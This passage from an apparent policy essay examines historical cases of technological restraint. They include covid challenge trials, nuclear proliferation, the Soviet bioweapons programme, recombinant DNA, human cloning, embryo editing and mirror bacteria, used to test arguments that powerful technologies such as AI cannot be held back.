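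### Human challenge trials

In the final stage of an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a much smaller group and get an answer in about two months. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed that challenge trials replace the final stage for covid vaccines, and about 38,000 people volunteered. But the first covid challenge study did not begin until early 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines.

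AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought the vaccines two months sooner. Assuming the pandemic's costs in the United States were spread evenly over 25 months, ending it two months earlier would have saved between $0.8 trillion and $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A second method, which compares American deaths before and after vaccines arrived, gives an estimate of about 20,000 lives saved. AI Impacts suggests that the savings worldwide would have been trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives.

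All these figures assume that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020. They would first have had to grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that causes only mild illness, which AI Impacts itself says takes at least eight months. If they had started when Eyal and his colleagues made their proposal, they would have been ready in November at the earliest, the month in which Pfizer and Moderna announced that their ordinary trials had succeeded.

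Other estimates also depend on preparation time. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that found challenge trials could save between one and eight months. Berry, Berry and colleagues simulated 756 combinations of conditions in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (2020). Challenge trials did best when researchers could set them up quickly or the disease spread slowly. In most other cases, an ordinary trial that could stop as soon as the results were clear did better.

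*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) gives the most detailed history of the decisions about challenge trials, and argues that speed mattered more than ethics. The American government spent more than $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines, and the virus was so widespread that ordinary trials produced results quickly. Johnson & Johnson paid for a strain to use in challenge trials because it feared that the outbreak would fade before its own trial finished. When that trial went quickly, the company no longer needed the strain. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also had a strain made but never seriously meant to use it. They doubted that challenge trials would save time, and a volunteer's death might have damaged public trust in vaccines.

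AI Impacts attributes more of the delay to ethics boards. The United States created these boards in 1974 after scandals that included experiments in which doctors infected disabled children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook School in New York. A board can stop a study, and researchers cannot appeal. This may help explain why nobody had a challenge trial ready when the pandemic began. But in Rosenheck's account, companies and the NIH made the important decisions of 2020.

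Challenge trials have since become more common. On 7 July 2026 an Oxford ethics committee approved a new covid study, according to the Jenner Institute's *COVHIC003*. Researchers will infect vaccinated volunteers with an Omicron variant and pay them up to £3,935 each. In April 2026 the British company hVIVO (2026) announced a late-stage challenge trial of a whooping cough vaccine with more than 500 participants. Its chief scientific officer, Catchpole, writes in *A Landmark Moment for Pertussis Vaccine Development* that the vaccine could become the first to win approval based on two challenge trials, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

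Medical researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so they had not refused the technique before covid. But they were slow to use it in the emergency of 2020, and it is uncertain how much harm the delay caused.

### Who would have gained

Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is that nobody may have been able to collect most of the value. The table compares AI Impacts' estimates of the total benefit with what a single party might have gained.

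| | Benefit to everyone | Gain to one party able to act |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power in place of coal | $16 billion a year in cheaper electricity, $30 billion a year in avoided climate damage, 20,000 lives a year | a share of the $16 billion |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | about $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Covid challenge trials | trillions of dollars, hundreds of thousands of lives or more | perhaps billions of dollars for a vaccine maker |

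A power company that replaces a coal plant with a reactor earns nothing from the lives it saves. A large country that cooled the planet would keep perhaps a hundredth of the benefit, or less. In a study for AI Impacts, Heninger writes that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions more by finishing their vaccines two months earlier. Korzekwa, also writing for AI Impacts, doubts this because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Each party's potential gain may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, though $10 billion is still a large sum to give up.

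The cases also help test Barnett and colleagues' proposed rule that people can refuse a technology only if it has a good substitute or its benefits are slow to arrive. Countries that rejected nuclear power could burn coal and gas or import electricity. France, which had little oil, embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, as the rule would predict. The benefits of geoengineering are mostly decades away, and a coastal city can build sea walls for a similar cost or less. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that wealth and better infrastructure already protect people from much of the harm climate change can do. In the case of covid vaccines, ordinary trials were the substitute.

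The rule holds only if "substitute" means something that suits the party making the decision. Coal is a poor substitute for nuclear power if one counts the people it kills. Ordinary trials were also a poor substitute for challenge trials if challenge trials could have saved two months. None of the three technologies offered one party a large and immediate advantage that it could not get another way, so these cases cannot show whether anyone could refuse a technology that did.

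### How people held back

Norms played a part in all three cases. Korzekwa thinks that a company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked a fine and also the refusal of doctors and regulators to work with it again. Norms vary from place to place, which is why France built reactors and Italy closed them. They are probably strongest when a field is young. A few respected scientists could keep geoengineering out of the journals while hardly anyone worked on it, but a taboo is much harder to impose once many people have built careers in a field, as they have in AI. Korzekwa adds that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear plant under construction, while a data centre training a powerful AI may look like one updating a search engine.

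Opposition often began with small groups. Protesters stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, long before there was a national movement against nuclear power, and a few groups were enough to stop the Harvard balloon flight.

Past disasters also influenced these decisions for decades. Opponents of nuclear power cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa was unsure whether such events cause opposition or just give opponents a good example. Merkel had reversed an earlier plan to phase out nuclear power and changed course only after Fukushima, which suggests that disasters do cause opposition, at least to nuclear power. The effect can fade. In a June 2026 survey reported by the Los Angeles Times, about 55 per cent of Italians supported new kinds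 of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

Regulators also had reason to be cautious because the public blames them for approving something that kills people but hardly notices when they delay something that would have saved lives. AI Impacts found this pattern in ethics boards, and it would also help explain why American nuclear regulators kept adding rules. However, this incentive depends on how a government designs its institutions. Britain put its covid challenge programme under a taskforce led by Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist whose job was to get vaccines quickly. The taskforce treated delay as a harm, and Britain became the first country to run a covid challenge study.

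## Weapons that states built, abandoned or left unbuilt

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons, rather than nuclear power, the true test of whether people can control technology, because a country that closes its reactors can burn gas, but no other weapon does the same job as an atomic bomb. They think people have failed this test, since many countries built the bomb and kept it despite efforts to stop them. But about twice as many countries considered building one and did not.

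### The first bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann obtained results in Berlin that the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained as the splitting of uranium atoms. By 1943 Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan had all put scientists to work on a possible bomb. The United States tested one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, less than seven years after the discovery. This is the best single case for the pursuit claim, because five governments saw that an enormously powerful weapon might be possible and all five investigated it.

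The atomic bomb is poor evidence that a technology cannot be prevented, because hardly anyone tried to prevent it. In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues outside Germany to keep their results on fission secret, but a team in Paris refused and published, which was enough to defeat his effort. Even so, Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, and later that year he helped to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build one.

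States can also research a bomb without going on to build one. In the summer of 1942, German and American physicists knew roughly the same things, but their countries made opposite choices. The Americans moved from research to production, at an eventual cost of about $2 billion. The Germans concluded that they could not spare the resources for such an immense effort during the war, and that nobody else was likely to manage it either. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, they continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme. They gave up the weapon because they did not expect to have it in time, not out of restraint.

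The Americans did not know this. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence from Germany, and the warning helped his case for speeding up the American work. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that conclusion while any doubt remained. By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was speaking to congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. In November the scientific head of an Allied mission that had searched captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

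The belief that the United States was in a race with Germany was reasonable at first, and it was enough to start the project. In a stag hunt, the news about Germany would have been a reason to stop. The United States carried on because by then its leaders had other uses for the bomb and had already paid for much of it.

### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He wrote in his 1985 memoir that he had convinced himself the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one (passage posted by Miller, 2005). In another extract, *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Late that year, when it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on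 Christmas Eve.

The same museum's introduction to *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. Marnham points out in *Shadow of the Bomb* that a few others, including Meitner and Max Born, had refused to join it.

Rotblat drew on conversations before and after he left to explain why the others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory was right, the motive Oppenheimer later expressed as "technically sweet". Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

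He was writing forty years later and had some reason to judge the others harshly, but his account is useful because it separates the scientists' motives for starting the work from their motives for continuing it. Many of them came to Los Alamos because they feared Germany. After that fear ended, curiosity, habit and a different enemy were enough to keep them there.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat keep his reason for leaving secret, so Rotblat could not try to persuade his colleagues to stop as well. His departure had no visible effect on a project that employed more than 100,000 people. One person's refusal matters more when few others can do the work, or when it leads them to stop too.

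### How far the bomb spread

In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, rejected the plan, and the attempt at prevention failed among the strongest powers. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

*When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Another summary of the paper gives sixteen programmes, so at least one case is hard to classify. About a third of the countries that explored nuclear weapons acquired them, compared with about 60 per cent of those that launched a programme, by either count. Stopping seems to be easier before a programme is launched, although the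 most determined governments are also the most likely to launch one.

The totals depend on definitions. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), based mainly on Bleek's work, does not count Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as former nuclear powers. Soviet weapons remained on their territory after the Soviet Union broke up, but the three countries never had operational control of them. Counting the countries able to build a bomb, instead of those interested in one, gives a similar result, though the two groups are not identical. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries had the technical capacity, and ten of them built a bomb.

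People at the time expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, and six or seven in 1975, depending on whether India's 1974 test counts as having a weapon. There are nine today. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

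Kennedy qualified his forecast with the words "unless we are successful", so it was not exactly wrong. He was arguing for a treaty, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban that August. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those that had them promised to work towards disarmament. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) suggests that the old fear of civil reactors leading to bombs was partly a self-defeating prophecy, since officials who believed it worked to stop it from coming true. A frightening forecast can lead people to negotiate if they think negotiation has a chance, but in a race, talk of inevitability can lead them to speed up instead.

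### Sweden

Sweden is a good test of the claim that whatever can be built will be built because it was rich, technically advanced, neutral and close to the Soviet Union. Jonter (2010) found in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that by 1968 Sweden could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years. The Stimson Center's *Atomic Bombast* (1996) calls countries in this position "virtual" nuclear weapon states.

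The Swedish armed forces asked for a study of the atomic bomb within weeks of Hiroshima. Defence scientists later planned for an arsenal of 100 weapons, and Tage Erlander, the prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first supported this. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the plan lost its supporters one group at a time.

Erlander's Social Democratic Party was divided over nuclear weapons, and its women's federation led the opposition to them. In 1956 he persuaded the party board to put off a decision, and he later put it off again. The government paid for "protection research", which was officially about defending Sweden from nuclear attack but also covered the design of weapons. Supporters could still believe that the option was open, and opponents gained time to campaign. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes wanted the bomb and 36 per cent did not. By 1965, 17 per cent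 wanted it and 69 per cent were against.

The armed forces lost their enthusiasm too. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the money, and the air force feared that it would have to give up a new fighter aircraft to pay for the bomb. The United States sold Sweden missile technology and cheap reactor fuel, on condition that Sweden did not use the fuel in weapons. As Sweden came to rely on these supplies, it had more to lose by building a bomb. In 1960 American officials secretly decided to be ready to help Sweden if the Soviet bloc attacked it. Jonter found no evidence that they told the Swedes, but Swedish commanders came to believe that American nuclear weapons protected them. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968.

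In Sweden, delaying the weapon allowed demand for it to collapse. People who say that restraint "only delays" a technology assume that demand for it stays the same during the delay.

### South Korea and South Africa

South Korea stopped under much heavier pressure. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew an army division and he started to doubt that the Americans would defend his country. American officials discovered the programme, pressed France not to sell him a plant it needed, and warned him that he was putting loans and the alliance at risk. He gave up the plant in early 1976. South Korea still has no nuclear weapons, although North Korea has been testing them since 2006.

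South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its white minority government had made six by 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president and ordered officials to dismantle them. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in 1993. He said his predecessors had wanted a deterrent when Cuban troops were in Angola and South Africa had no allies. The Cubans had since agreed to leave and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries.

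Critics have suspected that the government had another motive, to avoid leaving nuclear weapons to the black majority it expected to take power. De Klerk had good reason not to mention this, and the timing fits both accounts. In either case, the government dismantled working weapons because the political situation had changed.

### Why most states held back

Protection by an ally is probably the most important explanation. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, used the behaviour of nuclear powers in past crises to judge which side they would take in a conflict between a country that wanted the bomb and its enemies. A country that can count on such help has less need of its own bomb and more to lose by angering its protector. But alliances don't explain every case. Britain and France built bombs despite being allies of the United States, and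 South Africa had no protector when it disarmed.

Outside pressure works best on countries that depend on those applying it. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme, while Pakistan and North Korea endured sanctions and built the bomb. Force also has a mixed record. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret programme, which ended only when defeat in the 1991 Gulf War let inspectors in.

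The treaty's effect is harder to judge. Sweden signed it after support for the bomb had collapsed, South Korea ratified it while its programme was still running, and South Africa joined after de Klerk had given his order. The treaty did not decide the outcome in any of these cases. It may have mattered more to countries that never started, because inspections gave them some assurance about their neighbours. *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017) lists Argentina and Brazil among the countries that pursued nuclear weapons. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Rivals in a stag hunt would want such an arrangement, though historians disagree about how seriously either country wanted a bomb.

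Cost alone seldom decided whether a state built a nuclear bomb. North Korea, for example, built one while many of its people were starving. Cost mattered in Sweden because generals and voters could insist on spending the money on something else.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that an ally's protection is a substitute for a national bomb, so their rule about substitutes still holds. That is fair for South Korea and partly for Sweden. But this substitute depends on another government, which can withdraw it. SIPRI reports that in 2025 several European countries, including Germany, wanted arrangements with France and Britain to supplement American protection. In May 2026 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their third review conference in a row. If more countries come to doubt their protectors, some that ended nuclear weapons programs may restart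 them.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. His advisers thought the weapons unpredictable and of little use to a country with a nuclear arsenal. They also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to obtain a cheap means of mass killing. In 1972 governments agreed on a convention that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but includes no system of inspection.

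The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. It hid much of the work inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and exposed the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its former leaders, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

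The secret Soviet program is the best historical support for Vinge's warning that a ban only determines who gets ahead. The convention restrained governments that meant to keep their word, while the Soviet Union got ahead. Yet if a rival's lead had left the United States no choice, it would have gone back to making biological weapons when it learned the truth, and it did not. Barnett and colleagues' rule explains Nixon's decision, because he had nuclear weapons as a substitute, but it does not explain the Soviet decision, because the Soviet Union had the same substitute.

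Compliance with the nuclear treaty is also easier to check than compliance with the biological one. Making material for nuclear weapons requires large plants that inspectors can visit, whereas a laboratory for biological weapons can look much like one for vaccines.

### Weapons that stayed on paper

In 1954 Edward Teller proposed a bomb of ten gigatons. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas puts this at 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It would have been 200 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested. Nobody built it, but states gave up little by not building it, because no commander had a target that needed such a bomb and the armed forces wanted smaller ones that missiles could carry. Maas also gives the similar example of radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned them, even though an attempt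 to ban them by treaty failed.

States have returned to some of the weapons on his list. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964 and a plan for missile defences in space in the early 1990s. SIPRI reports that Russia claimed in 2025 to have flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile more than 14,000 kilometres after several failures. The Trump administration is planning a missile defence system called Golden Dome, which includes interceptors in space and could cost an estimated $1.2 trillion. Bostrom's completion conjecture predicts such returns, but they can take decades. About sixty years passed between the American decision to cancel the cruise missile and the test Russia claimed.

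Governments banned weather warfare when they had little to give up. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over supply routes in South-East Asia to prolong the rainy season, though nobody could be sure how much extra rain fell. The United States ended the operation in July 1972, after reporters exposed it. A 1977 convention banned the hostile use of environmental changes with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The flights had stopped five years before governments signed any such treaty, although Maas credits treaties with ending the programme. Von Neumann had warned that people would exploit control of the climate once they had it, and the Americans did try. The convention has never really been tested, because no government yet has a weather weapon that works well enough to be worth using.

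### One builder and many abstainers

It is easy to reconcile the fact that some country built the bomb with the fact that most capable countries did not. If each of 31 countries had an independent one-in-three chance of building it, two thirds would hold back on average, but the chance that all 31 would hold back would be only about one in 290,000.

The 31 countries' decisions were linked. The Soviet Union built its bomb largely because the United States had one, and Pakistan built its bomb largely because India had one. Other countries held back partly because the American arsenal seemed to protect them. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that all 31 could have done without the bomb. The Manhattan Project is also weak evidence that Sweden was bound to build one.

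The nuclear record is less reassuring for technologies that need only one builder to do the damage. Having nine nuclear-armed countries instead of 25 has probably made everyone much safer, because fewer governments can start a nuclear war. But an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would need only one builder, so the refusal of 21 out of 31 countries to build such a machine would not prevent it.

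## Biological research that scientists halted or held back

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about technologies that could do enormous damage even if only one person built them. In Wired in 2000, he singled out genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules) because their products might copy themselves. An engineered germ that escapes from a laboratory can keep multiplying, while a bomb explodes only once.

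### Relinquishment

Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He rejected the defences he had considered. He thought, for example, that an artificial immune system powerful enough to protect all life from runaway machines might itself attack living things.

Joy expected relinquishment to be harder than nuclear arms control because companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary commercial uses. Ideas are also easier to copy than the uranium for bombs is to mine and refine. Checking compliance would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and trade secrets, and scientists brave enough to report wrongdoing. Joy took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons, but that decision is an awkward model because the Soviet Union had secretly continued making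 them.

Kurzweil replied six months later in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared Joy's fears, which he had helped to cause, but he thought nobody could relinquish a field as broad as nanotechnology. He argued that many separate projects were making parts smaller for different reasons, and that a company or country that dropped out would commit "economic suicide". A ban would also push the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. In his 2005 book he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in these fields, and that even this would probably fail to prevent the dangers.

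But Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He approved of a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how broad a ban could be.

Since the 1970s biologists have tried several narrow bans, each time giving up one kind of work while the rest of the field carried on. Their experience can show whether a narrow ban lasts, whether it leads people to continue the work in secret and how much control it needs, but it cannot refute Kurzweil's objection to broad bans.

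### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus with DNA from a gut bacterium. Colleagues pointed out that the virus could cause tumours in rodents, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that the signatories found most worrying. Several signatories were among the people best placed to do those experiments. They had no power to enforce the pause, but no one is known to have broken it.

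About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume the recombinant DNA experiments that scientists had paused. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause, now argued for ending it. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be held liable for accidents. The meeting agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety measures for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the researchers it funded.

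The rules affected a race to make bacteria produce human insulin. A Harvard team had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory because the NIH required very strict containment for work with human genes. Genentech, a new Californian company, and its partners used DNA they made chemically, which the restriction did not cover, and announced their success in 1978. No accident occurred, the NIH relaxed its rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

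The pause was a short delay, since Berg and his colleagues never meant to give up the technology. Seven months passed between their letter and Asilomar, and almost two years between the letter and the NIH rules. This delay refutes Kurzweil's claim that ethical debates had never delayed a biological technology by even a week. But it provides no evidence on whether biologists could have stopped for good, because they didn't try.

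The pause in recombinant DNA research is evidence that a profession can act quickly. Scientists in several countries were competing for the same discoveries, and they stopped because eleven colleagues asked them to. Each could expect the wait to be short and rivals to wait too, so they had little to lose by holding back. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do. The agreement did not extend to people outside the profession's open discussions. The Asilomar meeting left biological weapons off its agenda, and Soviet military scientists were soon using the new techniques in secret.

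### Human cloning

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries later banned using the same method to produce a child. Britain passed its law in 2001, less than three weeks after a court found that existing rules did not cover cloned embryos. The United States has never passed a federal ban, because legislators who all opposed cloned babies could not agree whether to allow cloned embryos for research.

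A few people have claimed to have cloned a child. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl. It never produced the girl or any DNA evidence. No birth of a cloned child has been confirmed in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep.

Barnett and colleagues attribute the absence of human cloning to its slow payoff, and think that one generation of restraint reveals little. The slow payoff is a reasonable explanation of why governments have not tried, since a state that cloned its best scientists would have to wait more than twenty years to employ the clones, who might prefer other work. But it doesn't explain why no private clinic has produced a clone, because a couple who wanted a clone of a dead child would have to wait only nine months for the birth.

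Low demand is a better explanation for the lack of human clones, since most infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment or donated eggs and sperm. But some demand for cloning exists where it is legal. An American company clones pet dogs for about $50,000 each, and in 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won a major tournament riding six clones of one mare. In a world of eight billion people, somebody would probably pay a lot for a human clone, and Vinge's argument from competition requires only one clinic willing to produce it.

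The method's high failure rate may matter more than demand or delay. Scientists did not report cloning monkeys by Dolly's method until 2018, when a team in Shanghai produced two healthy infants from fetal cells, using 21 surrogate mothers. With adult cells, the team needed 42 surrogates to produce two infants, and both soon died. A doctor who tried this with people would need dozens of women, many of whom would miscarry, and the child might be seriously ill. Such a project would be expensive, hard to hide and repellent even to people who don't object to cloning in principle.

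Human cloning is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, because nobody has shown that doctors could clone an adult human with a tolerable number of failures. Dolly the sheep showed only that cloning an adult mammal was possible. The taboo on human cloning will face a harder test if researchers make cloning monkeys routine.

### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to all of the resulting person's descendants, whereas edits to the genes in a patient's blood cells affect only that patient. CRISPR, a tool that biologists adapted for gene editing in 2012, made both kinds of editing much easier. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it.

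But in November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors could already reliably stop a father from passing it on at conception, so the girls gained little from the risk. A third child from the project was born later. Scientists around the world condemned He, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

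The scientific consensus was clear, but nobody was responsible for enforcing it. Joy had written that relinquishment would require scientists to speak up even when doing so would harm them personally. Several American scientists knew or suspected what He was planning, and some advised him against it, but none made it public. A reporter revealed it after the twins were born.

No confirmed imitator appeared in the seven years after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, although thousands of laboratories can edit cells and most large cities have a fertility clinic. His punishment may have done more to prevent such experiments than earlier efforts to stop them. The lack of imitators counts against the claim that competition forces rivals to follow whoever goes first.

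One reason nobody did is that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. This fits Barnett and colleagues' rule about substitutes. Editing would have fewer substitutes if it could make children much healthier or cleverer than their parents. But intelligence depends on a great many genes, most with tiny effects, and nobody knows how to change so many safely.

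In 2025 several American start-ups said they were working towards edited embryos, including one that first called itself the Manhattan Project. Another, Preventive, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman. It promised not to start a pregnancy unless its research showed that the method was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had been looking at countries where the law might allow the procedure, such as the United Arab Emirates. Critics of national bans expect people to get around them in this way.

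Opponents have also become more active. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Many of their members develop treatments that do not affect a patient's descendants, and another scandal could damage their business. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it. The American restriction is less secure than most because it is a budget clause that stops the drug regulator from considering such trials, and Congress has to renew it every year.

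### Mirror life

All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" components. These molecules differ from their mirror images as a left glove differs from a right one. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution cannot produce one from existing life by small steps, so mirror life will exist only if somebody makes it.

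Some biologists wanted to make mirror bacteria. Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in February 2019 to find exciting, high-risk ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and that mirror bacteria were a favourite. That year the foundation awarded $3 million for work on mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Also in 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological risks, including mirror life.

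Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that nobody should create a mirror organism. The 38 authors included recipients of the $3 million grant. Two of them, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life.

Adamala and colleagues reasoned that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria. The viruses and other microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to control mirror bacteria. The team could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people. They called their analysis uncertain, and most of them had been sceptical at first. They also saw little to gain, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules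 without mirror bacteria. They thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least ten years away.

They proposed a form of fine-grained relinquishment. They asked funders not to support any attempt to create mirror bacteria, and governments to consider laws against such attempts. They also wanted controls on a few key components, so that anyone who tried would face several difficult and expensive steps. They recommended no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells.

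Two researchers wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The American National Academies began an independent study.

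In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief that, according to United Nations University, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by scientists at the National University of Singapore, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium.

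The strongest measure so far is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), which forbids federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers and institutions that fail to report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to set up similar oversight, warning that refusing may affect their eligibility later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. No treaty prohibits mirror life by name.

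### Is the warning premature?

Some researchers think the alarm came too early. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones and questions the value of warning about them so long before anyone could make them.

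His point about competition is plausible. The Singapore scientists, who support a ban on creating mirror life, agree that a mirror bacterium would start with fewer nutrients it could use. They also describe many of the feared effects as extrapolations that nobody can confirm without making the organism. Adamala and colleagues suggested partly getting around this by studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. The results could make the danger look much smaller or larger, but would not settle how a whole organism would behave in the wild.

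The objection that the warning came too early is weaker, since norms are easiest to establish in a young field, as the taboo on geoengineering research suggested. An early warning can still do harm if it makes funders drop useful research too. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and the Singapore scientists say there is no consensus on the point at which research toward a mirror bacterium should stop.

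### What mirror life tests

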